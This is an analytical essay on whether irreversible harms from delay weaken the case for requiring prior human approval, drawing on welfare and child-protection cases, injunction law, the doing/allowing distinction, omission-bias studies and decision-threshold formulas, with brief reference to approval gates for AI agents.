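# Irreversible Harms from Delay and Inaction as a Counterweight to Requiring Prior Approval

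## Prior approval, irreversible harm and the objection from delay

Prior approval is a rule that an action may not take effect until an authorised person has agreed to it. Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and drug regulators work under such rules, and engineers now build them into software that acts on its own. The alternative is retrospective review, in which the action takes effect at once and a person checks it afterwards, with power to stop or correct it. A common argument for prior approval is that some actions do irreversible harm, so a later check comes too late. The objection is that waiting does irreversible harm as well. For example, while a request sits in a queue, a child is abused again, a patient gets worse, or a tenant is evicted before a payment arrives.

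Current guidance on AI agents, programs that carry out chains of actions with little supervision, already sorts actions by whether they can be undone. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes the standard safety pattern as an approval gate, where a risky action waits for a person. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every step of a long chain and should make decisions at set points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends confirmation prompts before high-impact actions for agents that take irreversible actions.

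Suppose a welfare agency runs software that compares the income claimants declare with their tax records. On a Monday, the software finds a mismatch and proposes suspending one claimant's benefit. Under prior approval, the benefit continues while the proposal waits for review. On Thursday, an officer sees that the higher figure comes from a job the claimant left last year and rejects the proposal, and the claimant never hears of it. Under retrospective review, the benefit stops on Monday. The same officer finds the same mistake five weeks later and restores the benefit with arrears, but the claimant has gone without the money for those five weeks.

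### Why the check should come first

The U.S. Supreme Court made a forceful case for checking first in *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972). Statutes in Florida and Pennsylvania let a creditor have the sheriff seize household goods, such as Mrs Fuentes's stove and stereo, before the debtor had been heard. The Court held that the hearing must come "at a time when the deprivation can still be prevented". It reasoned that a later hearing might return the goods, and might bring damages too, but could not undo the fact that an arbitrary taking had already happened.

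The argument is stronger because later remedies work badly in practice. Under the Pennsylvania rules, a debtor who wanted any hearing at all had to start a lawsuit. Mrs Fuentes told the Court that in 442 such seizures in Dade County's small-claims courts in 1969, not one debtor had used the procedure for getting goods back quickly. The Court reported her figure without vouching for it, but the pattern is easy to believe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, raises a related worry in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Agencies with heavy caseloads often review only a sample of automated decisions, after those decisions have taken effect, so a person outside the sample may live with an error that nobody notices.

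When action comes before review, the system relies on the actor's own confidence. The U.S. Supreme Court gave little weight to the bond that creditors in Florida and Pennsylvania had to post, because a bond tests only how strongly the applicant believes in his own case. A confidence score that software attaches to its own output is much the same kind of evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI agents err in patterns that a review of outputs does not reliably catch, and that no test before release can cover every sequence of actions they might take. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that some actions may be impossible to roll back.

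Economists reach a similar conclusion through the concept of option value. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells an example from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in which an authority must decide whether to let loggers clear a virgin redwood forest. Logging is final, while preservation leaves the authority free to log next year. If better information is coming, it is worth accepting some loss to wait for it. Fisher later stated the general rule that the reversible alternative deserves extra credit when costs and benefits are uncertain, time will reduce the uncertainty, and at least one alternative is irreversible. An approval step seems to meet these conditions, since an action put on hold on Monday can still go ahead on Thursday, and the delay gives an officer time to review the file. The argument is valid, but it assumes that holding the action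 back is the reversible choice.

### Irreversible, non-compensable and irreparable harm

Irreversible harm is harm after which nobody can restore the earlier state. Sunstein shows that this definition is unclear. Because time runs one way, every loss is irreversible under some description, even an afternoon spent on tennis instead of work. Restoration also often depends on what people will spend and how long they will wait, since they can replant a cleared forest. Nor is irreversible harm always serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. The term is therefore of little use until someone specifies which earlier state matters and how bad it is to lose it.

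Non-compensable harm, unlike irreversible harm, is defined by whether any later payment or benefit can make it good to the person who suffered it. The claimant whose benefit stopped by mistake will never get those five weeks back, so her loss is irreversible. If she had savings and the agency pays the arrears with interest, she ends up roughly where she would have been, so the loss is compensable. If she had no savings and lost her home, the same payment does not make the loss good. Harm can also be reversible but non-compensable. A patient who recovers completely from an avoidable and agonising illness has her health back, but it is not obvious that any sum of money makes up for the agony.

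The distinction mattered in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976). The agency had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefit without a hearing, on the basis that it would pay him in full for the missing months if he later won. The Court agreed to hear his case because he had at least a colourable claim that back pay would not make good the damage. It ruled against him on the merits, partly because disability benefits do not depend on financial need. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before an agency cut off welfare, because the recipient might lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". The trial judges in that case, in a passage that Open Casebook reprints, had called it unconscionable to cut off a person in "brutal need" without a hearing.

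The figures in *Mathews* do not fit the result well. A claimant waited more than a year between the cut-off of payments and a decision after a hearing. A supporting brief cited government statistics for 1965 showing that the median family of a disabled worker had $940 in liquid assets, about a third of such families' median annual income. LexPlug's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a student case brief, reports that Justice Brennan pointed out in his dissent that Eldridge lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession after the payments stopped. Whether a late payment compensates a claimant thus depends a good deal on the claimant's savings. A rule-writer who classifies "suspend payment" as reversible, because the agency can always pay arrears, will be badly wrong about some claimants.

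Lawyers use a third term, irreparable harm. A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction, a court order that binds the other side before trial, must show that irreparable harm is likely without it. *A Mild Winter* (2013) sets out the full test, which also covers the plaintiff's chances of winning and the balance of hardship between the parties. In *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions*, Boudreaux (2025) describes the older principle, which favoured an injunction when money damages were inadequate to the injury. By that principle, irreparable harm is closer to non-compensable harm than to irreversible harm, though the two ideas overlap. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2017) writes that a loss may be irreparable because nothing restores the earlier state, or because what people can do about it is not enough.

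The harm in these cases happens while the court is still deciding, so the law of injunctions has always treated delay as a source of irreparable loss. Either party can suffer this loss. Comparative Patent Remedies' *Sunstein on Irreparability, Irreversibility, and Injunctions* (2018), a blog post on the same article, gives the examples of a patent holder whose customers leave while the case is pending and a defendant whom a mistaken injunction drives out of business, with a bond too small to cover the loss.

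### Two errors, and what happens during the wait

Prior approval exists to reduce errors of acting (taking an unwarranted action), but it risks errors of waiting (holding back a warranted one).

Errors of waiting arise from delay or refusal, which need different remedies. Approval time is the time from the request to the decision, including time in the queue. The decision window is the time within which the action can still prevent the harm. In a case of delay, the officer approves a warranted action after some or all of the window has passed. In a case of refusal, the officer never approves it. Hiring more officers reduces approval time by shortening the queue, but it doesn't help a person whose request an officer wrongly refused. Wrongful refusals are likely to occur mainly in marginal cases, where competent decision-makers would disagree, whereas delay affects clear and doubtful cases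 alike.

Delay can also lead to refusal. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) models a decision in which a warranted action loses value as time passes. This loss raises the action threshold, which is how probable it must be that the action is warranted before acting has the lower expected loss. A risky treatment worth giving at nine in the morning on moderate evidence may not be worth giving at noon on the same evidence, because it would achieve less by then. An officer who refuses at noon may be right to do so, but the patient has still lost a treatment that was warranted when the request came in.

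The loss from waiting depends on how the harm arrives, which differs across the three examples in the objection. For the child at home, the danger is a sudden event that may or may not happen on any given day. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it happens while the action is on hold. With a constant hazard rate *h* and an approval time *T*, the chance that the harm occurs during the wait is 1 − e^(−*hT*). At a hypothetical rate of 1% a day, that chance is just under 3% for a three-day wait and about 26% for a thirty-day wait. Most short waits end without harm, so this sort of loss is easy to overlook until it happens. This danger fits the category of "uncertain deadline" in *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013), which covers how to represent losses from delay in decisions.

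A deteriorating patient cannot be spared by luck in this way, because the damage grows steadily with every hour of delay. The same paper calls this urgency.

In the payment example, delay makes the action itself less useful. Rent money that arrives on Tuesday stops an eviction on Wednesday, but the same sum arriving on Thursday is too late to stop it. *Time-Critical Reasoning* calls this the deadline case, in which delay does little or no harm up to a certain point and a great deal after it. Real payments usually also become gradually less useful before the deadline, since a tenant who is waiting may borrow on bad terms or go without food.

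### The objection

In *Fuentes*, *Goldberg* and *Mathews*, the proposed action was to take something away from a person, and waiting would have let that person keep it in the meantime, as Mrs Fuentes would have kept her stove until the hearing. Suppose instead that a welfare agency's software proposes on Monday to release emergency rent to a tenant who faces eviction on Wednesday. Under prior approval, the officer agrees on Thursday, too late to prevent the eviction. Under retrospective review, the money goes out on Monday, and if the officer later finds that the tenant did not qualify, the agency loses one payment, some of which it may recover. Delay is the irreversible choice in this case, so the redwood argument favours the payment. Sunstein makes the same observation about environmental rules, where regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility".

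The objection generalises from cases like the tenant's:

1. Approval takes time.
2. Some losses that occur in that time are beyond repair.
3. Those losses count on the same scale as losses from wrongful action.
4. In some classes of case they exceed the losses that approval prevents.
5. So in those classes irreversibility does not support requiring prior approval.

Approval takes time, and people may underestimate how much. In *Mathews* the government conceded that a hearing decision took ten to eleven months from the request. Turan treats a reviewer's attention as a finite resource that each escalated action uses up, which implies that requiring approval for one action can lengthen the wait for others. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes suspending only the steps that depend on the held action's output and letting the rest continue. This is a partial remedy, because the held action waits as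 long as before. Discussions of the burdens of oversight also tend to focus on the wrong party. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the burden on deploying agents and the loss of the autonomy that makes them useful, but the objection concerns harm to the tenant, who did not deploy the agent.

Premise 2 is hard for a defender of prior approval to reject because it applies the defender's own standard. If five weeks without income can do damage that back payments do not repair when an agency wrongly stops a benefit, the same five weeks can do that damage when the agency is slow to start one. Moral disagreement arises over Premise 3, because someone who thinks inflicting a harm is worse than failing to prevent an equal one will not measure the two on the same scale.

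Premise 4 is empirical, and testing it requires care about what counts for and against approval. Approval prevents only the wrongful actions that the reviewer catches, which may be far fewer than the system proposes. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If reviewers at an approval gate did the same, approval would change about one decision in twenty, while every request would have to wait. However, high agreement may reflect well-placed trust, and the one decision in twenty may be the one that would have done the most damage. Losses from wrongful refusal count against approval, as do losses from delay.

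The conclusion removes only one reason for prior approval, in certain classes of case, and does not affect any others. The Justices in *Fuentes* held that a debtor has a right to be heard first even if she would lose at the hearing, so her right does not depend on how many mistakes hearings prevent. Anyone who defends prior approval as a right of this kind can accept all five steps of the argument.

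The objection leaves a role for human review. In the tenant's case, an officer still reads the file after the payment and can correct the agency's records and fix the software. The objection also does not show that every urgent case qualifies, because urgency raises the losses from waiting without lowering the losses from acting wrongly. Removing a child from a family is urgent if the danger is real, but removing a child who is not in danger does harm that may itself be irreversible. A request of that kind might fail premise 4 however short the decision window. It may also leave room for a holding measure, a limited and temporary step that reduces the danger while approval is pending. For example, an agency that must wait until morning for permission to remove a child can sometimes send a social worker to the house that night.

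## Whether harm from waiting counts as much as harm from acting

Premise 3 of the objection gives equal weight to losses from waiting and losses from wrongful action. If a social worker takes a girl away from parents who never hurt her, the state has broken up a family. If the social worker waits and the girl's father beats her, the father has injured her and the state has failed to stop him. Someone who thinks the state behaves worse in the first case, even if the girl suffers equally in both, can accept that waiting does irreversible harm and still demand stronger evidence for acting than for waiting.

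### Doing harm and allowing it

Hosein (2011), in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, illustrates the distinction with a case adapted from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Five people are drowning, and a driver can reach them in time only by running over someone who has fallen on the road and broken his leg. It seems wrong to drive on. The driver has a duty to save the five, but Hosein infers that the duty not to kill outweighs it, so that killing one person is worse than failing to save five.

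Counting harm done more heavily than harm allowed raises the probability of danger needed to justify acting. Suppose that removing a safe child and leaving an endangered child at home would do equal damage. If both errors count equally, the social worker should remove the child as soon as danger is more likely than not. If harm done counts three times as much as harm allowed, she should wait until danger is 75% likely. If it counts five times as much, the threshold is about 83%. Requiring a second person's agreement is one way to hold officials to the higher threshold.

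Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by the agent's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she held that an agent does harm by starting such a sequence or by keeping one going that would otherwise have stopped. An agent merely allows harm by failing to stop the sequence or by removing a barrier that would have stopped it. Foot connected this distinction to rights. She held that a right against interference is generally harder to override than a right to help, and that interfering with someone means starting a new sequence that harms him.

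Warren Quinn tried to explain why rights against interference should be stronger than rights to aid. He argued that if other people could injure a man whenever they would gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his own body, which would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this shows only that some rights must take precedence. For all Quinn had shown, rights over the upper half of the body might take precedence over rights over the lower half. Fiona Woollard bases her answer on the idea of imposition. For a body or a possession to belong to someone, other people must not be free to damage it or entitled to demand its use whenever they need it. She concludes that morality has to forbid doing harm and, within limits, permit allowing it.

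Only half of Woollard's defence of the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies easily to a public agency. The ban on doing harm applies in full, since a patient's body belongs to the patient no matter who operates. The permission to allow harm fits less well, because it exists to protect people from endless demands on their own bodies and belongings. A tenant who asks a welfare office for emergency rent is asking for money the office holds for people in that position, not for anything that belongs to the officer.

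Other philosophers deny that the distinction matters at all. James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who arrives meaning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Jones seems no better than Smith. Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, and that an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can be equally wicked. This reply works well for prior approval, where officials mean well and need to know what would justify acting. It also means that an official who lets a child suffer for no good reason cannot excuse herself by saying she only allowed it.

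### Bodies with a duty to protect

A passer-by who ignores a drowning swimmer behaves badly, but a lifeguard on duty who does so fails to meet the main obligation of the job. Child protection services, hospitals and welfare offices are more like the lifeguard. This gives some reason to think that, for such bodies, allowing harm is as bad as causing it, though it may not settle the question.

Sunstein and Vermeule (2006), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, defend a conclusion of this kind for governments in general. They assume the accuracy of a study that found each execution deters about eighteen murders. If the study is right, a state that refuses to execute murderers lets many innocent people die. The usual reply is that the state carries out executions but only fails to prevent murders. Sunstein and Vermeule think this reply fails because a government always has some policy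 in force, and choosing a set of penalties is an act whether or not the set includes death. Likewise, a court that rejects a homeowner's suit over a factory's air pollution gives the factory a right to pollute.

Sunstein and Vermeule add that the best reasons for excusing omissions apply to private people. A general duty to help others would limit their liberty, but an official can hardly complain that her liberty is limited when citizens ask her to act against domestic violence. Critics also say that the state must not execute anyone because it cannot reverse a mistaken execution. Sunstein and Vermeule reply that nobody can reverse a murder either, an argument that closely resembles the objection from delay.

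The deterrence figure is weak evidence. Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, calls the studies behind it highly suspect. The argument about governments does not depend on that figure, and Steiker disputes that argument separately. She accepts that governments have special moral duties, but denies that a murder the state failed to deter is therefore morally equivalent to an execution. *Killing in Good Conscience*, an article in the *New Criminal Law Review*, objects that the same logic would allow the state to commit other injustices whenever they were expected to prevent more injustice than they caused.

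Hosein gives the most detailed reply. He grants that a state is always acting, but argues that it can still allow harm without doing it, because the distinction between doing and allowing differs from the one between acts and omissions. A driver who has swerved onto the pavement must turn the wheel to avoid killing a pedestrian, and if he fails to turn it and runs the pedestrian down, he has still killed him. Both of Sunstein and Vermeule's packages involve state action, but only one has the state kill people. He adds that a state does not kill people merely because fewer would have died under another policy. If someone accidentally trips a traveller, she misses her flight, and a stranger murders her in the terminal, the stranger killed her, even though she would have lived if she hadn't been tripped.

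This seems right, and it shows that the distinction still makes sense for governments, though not that it keeps its full weight. Hosein argues that it does, because a duty to protect someone also strengthens the duty not to harm her. A bodyguard who punches his client breaches his duty to protect her, as he would if he let another man punch her. In an example Hosein borrows from Michael Moore, a father poisons his son for the insurance money, and the mother, who has an insurance policy of her own, withholds the antidote. Both owe the boy protection, yet the father still seems more to blame.

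But adding to both duties may change the ratio between them. Suppose, for illustration, that a stranger's duty not to harm has a weight of five and her duty to help has a weight of one. If a protective role adds five to each, the weights become ten and six. The gap is still four, but the ratio falls from five to less than two, and with equal damage on both sides the action threshold falls from 83% to about 63%. Hosein could reply that the role multiplies both duties instead of adding to them. His examples are consistent with either account, since they show only that harming remains worse.

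Most of Quinn's examples also concern harming one person to benefit another. He denies, for instance, that police officers may kill a bystander to save a witness they are guarding. His argument is strongest here, because the officers have no right to sacrifice the bystander's life. It is weaker when the same person faces both dangers. An unconscious patient may die of an infection or of the drug that treats it, and has good reason to want whichever course gives the better chance of survival. Child protection falls between these cases. The girl may suffer from being removed or from being left at home, but her parents can lose only if she is removed, and a policy of quick removal harms some children to protect others.

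Even people who agree with Sunstein and Vermeule can demand strong justification for acting. Sunstein and Vermeule themselves defend the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt by arguing that false convictions have much worse social consequences than false acquittals, without assuming that a jury does nothing when it acquits. A defender of prior approval could make the same argument about wrongful removals, but would then need evidence about how removal affects children.

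### Which step counts as the action

Which option counts as waiting depends on what is already happening. Two benefit claimants might have the same rent, no savings and the same doubt about whether they qualify, but one already receives the benefit and the other has just applied. The agency adopts a rule that software may not change anyone's payments until an officer agrees, which takes five weeks. During that time, the recipient is still paid and the applicant goes without. If both turn out to qualify, the rule has protected the recipient and harmed the applicant, though they differed only in whether the agency was already paying them.

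The agency can also move the starting point by redesigning its forms. If awards run until an officer ends them, ending one is an action and needs approval. If awards lapse after twelve months unless an officer renews them, renewal becomes the action, and a slow officer cuts off people who would have kept their money under the older design, even though their need is the same. When a rule requires approval for actions but not for inaction, the design of the forms therefore determines who is harmed by delay.

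Philosophical accounts of doing and allowing harm don't justify a rule that treats acting as worse than waiting, because they don't sort conduct simply by whether someone takes an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jonathan Bennett's example of a benefactor who rings her attorney to cancel a direct debit that was keeping a child alive. She acts, but she may count as allowing the child to starve, since she withdraws her own help. Frances Kamm's account supports the same conclusion. She holds that letting die is easier to justify partly because the victim loses only what he would have had through the agent's help. If a benefit is the agency's gift, then stopping it and refusing to start it both count as allowing hardship.

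That result will seem wrong to anyone who thinks a recipient has a right to her benefit. *Goldberg v. Kelly* treated welfare as an entitlement of people who qualify for it, and on that view stopping it by mistake takes something that is hers. But a statute that entitles everyone who qualifies also entitles the eligible applicant, and an agency that delays her application is withholding money it owes her. An interruption may still harm the recipient more than a delay harms the applicant, because the recipient has signed a lease relying on the payments. Officials can weigh that difference in the size of the harm without deciding whether they are doing harm or allowing it.

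An approval rule can withhold help and can also stop somebody else from giving it. In one of Hosein's examples, an attacker comes at a man with a baseball bat. The man could parry the blows, but a bystander has tied his hands, and the attacker breaks his legs. The bystander seems to share the blame. Hosein applies this to the state by imagining a mother who suspects that her former husband is abusing their son. The law forbids her to take the boy away herself, and the authorities act too late to prevent brain damage.

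He resists the conclusion that the state has done the equivalent of injuring the boy. He argues that limits on private force make everyone safer, so the state wrongs nobody by imposing them. This defence works only if the state offers something in return for the limits. If its approval procedure is so slow that help regularly arrives too late, the mother has given up her power to protect her son and received little for it. The same difficulty arises when a rule stops a willing doctor from treating a willing patient. On Kamm's account, the rule-maker would not merely be withholding help, because the help the patient loses was never the rule-maker's to give.

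### What the vaccination experiments found

Psychologists have tested how strongly people favour waiting when action and inaction both carry risk. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, call this preference omission bias, a tendency to favour omissions over otherwise equivalent acts. In their first experiment, 53 undergraduates read about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely, but its side effects kill some children, not necessarily those the disease would have killed. The students stated the highest death rate from side effects at which the government should still make the vaccine compulsory. Someone minimising deaths would accept 9 in 10,000. Only 9% gave an answer that high, while 57% gave a figure between 1 and 8, and 23% would accept no risk at all.

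The students then considered a variation in which the vaccine could kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. The share who accepted the maximum risk rose from 9% to 47%. The number of deaths was the same in both versions, so these students cared whether the vaccine would kill a child who would otherwise have lived. A fivefold increase in the vaccine's price made no difference.

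In a second experiment, Ritov and Baron asked 28 students whether they would vaccinate an imaginary child of their own and whether they would support a law requiring vaccination. Excluding four who had misunderstood the task, students accepted an average of up to about 5.5 deaths per 10,000 from the vaccine's side effects for the child and 5.75 for the law, compared with 10 from the flu. The students tolerated about 7 when the deaths came from the vaccine sometimes failing to work rather than from side effects.

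They became even more cautious when they knew that relevant information was unobtainable. In one version, only children with a high level of a certain chemical in the body could die from the vaccine, and no test for the chemical was available. The overall risk was unchanged, but the average limit fell to about 3.2. In a third experiment, with 30 students, 18 became less willing to vaccinate on hearing that an unidentifiable group was at risk from the vaccine, and 3 became more willing. When the unidentifiable group was at risk from the flu instead, 8 students moved one way and 10 the other. An approving officer may well react similarly, delaying an action because a fact about the dangers of acting is missing from the file, while hardly noticing which facts are missing about the dangers of waiting.

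The most extreme figures come from a fourth experiment, in which 40 students chose their own numbers. When the vaccine killed 10 in 100,000, the students would on average vaccinate only once the flu killed 2,584. A few very large answers can raise an average like this, so it is a poor guide to the typical student's answer.

Later work has both extended and disputed these findings. Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, sent surveys about real decisions to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had printed articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Parents who had refused the vaccine showed omission bias more often than the others. They were also more likely to believe that the vaccine was the greater danger, which is a reason to refuse it even without the bias. Connolly and Reb challenge the whole interpretation in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions: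 Where's the "omission"? Where's the "bias"?*

The original design gives grounds for both questions. In the first experiment the unbiased answer lay almost at the top of the scale, so careless answers could only make the students look more reluctant than they were. Carelessness does not explain why 68% of them accepted more risk, and only 4% less, when the vaccine could kill only children who would have died anyway. It is also unclear whether refusing a vaccine that every other parent accepts is an omission. Ritov and Baron write that most of their subjects show no bias, which is hard to reconcile with the results of their first experiment. They also cite earlier work in which people favoured acting when the decision-maker held a position of responsibility. Students' answers about an imagined epidemic may therefore be weak evidence about a social worker or a doctor.

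Ritov and Baron consider the preference a mistake. Suppose an official must either kill five people or let ten die, with all the victims drawn at random from one population. Everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if the official does nothing, so everyone has reason to want her to act. Ritov and Baron accept that a decision-maker may feel greater regret after causing a death, but think it selfish to let other people die to avoid that regret. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, a forum post on moral philosophy, similarly argues that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is not important in the right way to the people who may suffer it.

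The argument is strong when nobody knows who will be harmed. It is weaker once the victims are known, since the man lying on the road has no reason to agree that the driver should save the five. The students may have been reluctant to kill children who would otherwise have lived for the same reason. That reluctance is at least defensible for a compulsory vaccination law, which would kill some children and save others. It is hard to defend for a parent with one child, because that child bears both risks and vaccination lowers the total. Yet the students set almost the same limit in both cases, so they seem to have applied a rule that makes sense between different people to a choice that involves only one.

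### How courts treat the two errors

American constitutional law gives almost no weight to harm from waiting. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), Wisconsin officials had received repeated reports that a father was beating his son, Joshua. They took the boy into temporary custody, returned him for lack of evidence, and sent a caseworker who visited and recorded further injuries. In 1984 the father beat Joshua, who was four, so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Due Process Clause limits what the state may do to people but gives them no general right to protection from private violence.

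The majority reasoned that when the county sent Joshua home, it left him no worse off than if it had never acted, so its starting point was a world without child protection services. Justice Brennan's dissent started from the system Wisconsin had created. The state had told neighbours, doctors and police to report their suspicions to the county's social services department, so they had reason to think their part was done once they had reported. If the department then did nothing, Joshua was worse off than a child in a place where people knew they had to help the child themselves.

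The majority also observed that the father might have sued the officials under the same clause if they had acted too soon. That worry was realistic, since a federal appeals court held ten years later, in *Tenenbaum v. Williams* (1999), that officials who have time to get a court order must do so before removing a child. An American official who thinks only about constitutional liability therefore has a reason to wait.

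The *DeShaney* majority left Wisconsin free to make its officials liable under state law, so the decision should not be read as a moral judgment that Joshua's injuries did not count. Sunstein and Vermeule think courts refuse to enforce constitutional duties of protection largely because judges have limited capacity to do so, and so they think the moral criticism still applies. Hosein defends giving more weight to harm done, but he separates his view from the position, which some people associate with *DeShaney*, that the state has no duty to help at all.

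The European Court of Human Rights has found violations both when authorities waited too long to protect children and when they removed a child too hastily. In *Z and Others v. United Kingdom* (2001), a local authority had received reports about the severe neglect of four siblings from 1987 onwards but did not take them into care until 1992. The Court held that the United Kingdom had breached the children's right not to suffer inhuman or degrading treatment, even though their parents had neglected them. Two months later, in *K. and T. v. Finland*, the Court held that Finnish authorities had breached a family's right to respect for family life by taking a baby from her mother, who had a serious mental illness, immediately after the birth. The authorities had known for months that the baby was coming and had not properly considered milder measures. The Court accepted the emergency order for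 an older child, who was already living in a children's home.

The two judgments do not treat the errors exactly alike. A state that removes a child must show that the removal was necessary, while a state that leaves a child at home is in breach only if the authorities knew or should have known of the ill-treatment and failed to take reasonable steps. The tests differ partly because different rights are involved, but the difference also fits the moral view that doing harm needs more justification than allowing it.

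A defender of prior approval can reasonably hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, especially where the state would take something from one person to protect another. Harm from waiting can still count. In Foot's case, the five drowning people have a claim on the driver, though a weaker one than the man on the road, and most philosophers who give priority to not doing harm accept that saving enough lives would override that priority. Premise 3 may therefore need to discount harm allowed, which would make premise 4 harder to satisfy. Suppose harm done counts three times as much as harm allowed, and an approval rule prevents ten wrongful removals but causes a delay that leads to forty injuries, each as bad as a wrongful removal. The ten removals then count as thirty injuries, so the rule still does more harm than good.

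## Comparing two errors when neither can be repaired

If losses from waiting count at all, an official needs some way to weigh them against losses from acting wrongly. The standard method uses the probability *p* that an action is warranted, the loss *A* from taking it when it is not warranted, and the loss *W* from not taking it when it is. Anyone who thinks that doing harm is worse than allowing it can make *A* larger.

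### The action threshold

An official who acts has made a mistake only if the action was unwarranted, so her expected loss is (1 − *p*)*A*. If she holds back, she has made a mistake only if the action was warranted, and her expected loss is *pW*. Acting therefore has the lower expected loss when

*pW* > (1 − *p*)*A*,

which rearranges to *p* > *A*/(*A* + *W*). The fraction on the right is the action threshold.

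The welfare agency's software proposes emergency rent for a tenant facing eviction. Suppose that paying a tenant who does not qualify does 1 unit of damage, and failing to pay one who does qualify does 4. The agency should then pay if the chance that the tenant qualifies is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the two losses were swapped, the threshold would be 80%.

A low threshold leads to many mistakes. If the agency has 100 requests, each with a 30% chance of being warranted, paying them all means about 70 wrong payments and 70 units of loss. Refusing them all means about 30 mistakes but 120 units of loss. In *Irreparable Benefits*, Lichtman (2007) describes the same trade-off in court orders. A judge who wants the fewest errors should look only at which side will probably win, while a judge who wants to avoid the worst errors has to accept more errors overall. He thinks the choice between these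 aims has no general solution.

Irreversibility decides the question by itself only when just one of the two errors is irreversible. If a later payment can make good everything lost by waiting, *W* is zero and the threshold is 1, so the official should wait unless she is certain. If it can instead make good everything lost by acting wrongly, *A* is zero and any chance that the action is warranted is enough. When neither loss can be repaired, both numbers are above zero and the threshold depends on their ratio, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. A defender of prior approval who proves that wrongful removals do permanent damage has therefore shown that *A* is large, but the threshold may still be low if *W* is much larger.

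Doctors use the same rule. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a doctor who must decide whether to prescribe antibiotics for a sore throat without knowing whether streptococcus is the cause. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely the disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their answer as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not. Since *B* is also the loss from failing to treat a sick patient, this is the same formula as *A*/(*A* + *W*), with *H* as *A* and *B* as *W*. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of testing first, which brings in the value of information gained by waiting.

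Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting a future event twice by letting both the probability and the loss depend on it, a mistake that is easy to make outside medicine. Suppose a social worker takes *p* to be the chance that a father will injure his daughter. Then *W* must be the full loss from an injury. If *p* is instead the chance that the father is violent, *W* must be the average loss across violent fathers, including those who would not have hurt the girl in the period in question. Combining the first *p* with the second *W* discounts the injury twice, so waiting looks safer than it is.

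### How courts apply the rule before trial

Judges face the same choice when one side asks for an injunction before trial. Lichtman summarises a 1978 article in which the law professor John Leubsdorf argued that the rules for these orders make most sense as an attempt to minimise expected error. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) turned the idea into a formula, under which a court should grant the injunction only if *P* × *H*p exceeds (1 − *P*) × *H*d. *P* is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, *H*p is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court wrongly refuses the injunction, and *H*d is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it.

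In that case, a manufacturer of surgical staplers had ended its contract with its American distributor. The distributor was left with unsold stock, estimated to be worth between $10 million and almost $30 million, that dealers might hesitate to buy. The trial judge ordered the manufacturer to keep the contract going until trial, and the appeal court agreed. The distributor's loss was irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and could probably never pay damages. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond to cover what a mistaken injunction might cost the manufacturer. Posner added that if the two irreparable harms had been equal, the distributor would have needed only a better than 50% chance of winning at trial to get the injunction.

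Posner noticed that money from the bond might come too late to save the manufacturer. He counted the administrative cost of a bankruptcy as a reason against the injunction, because no later payment would recover it. He did not count the shareholders' full loss, reasoning that bankruptcy mostly divides up a loss the business's failure has already caused. That reasoning may work for a company, but a tenant who loses her home while waiting for overdue payments suffers a loss that cannot be divided among creditors.

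The formula attracted strong criticism. Judge Swygert, dissenting, accused the majority of a wholesale revision of the law. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* calls Posner's efforts to quantify procedure "an abomination in theory and practice". Posner accepted that judges usually cannot put numbers on these factors, and offered the formula as an aid to thinking, not a new legal standard. His critics are right that a judge learns nothing by inventing a figure for *H*p, but any fixed threshold still implies a ratio of losses. A child protection agency that removes children only when danger is at least 75% likely implicitly treats a wrongful removal as three times as harmful as a wrongful failure to remove.

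English judges reached a similar position without algebra. Hill (2025), in *Commercial Injunction*, reprints the steps Lord Diplock set out in *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975). If damages would adequately compensate the plaintiff and the defendant could pay them, the court should normally refuse the injunction. If damages would not adequately compensate the plaintiff, but the plaintiff could adequately compensate the defendant for a mistaken order, the risk of harm to the defendant is no reason to refuse it. If it is doubtful whether damages would be adequate for one side or for both, the judge has to balance the harms. The first two steps correspond roughly to the cases where *W* or *A* is zero.

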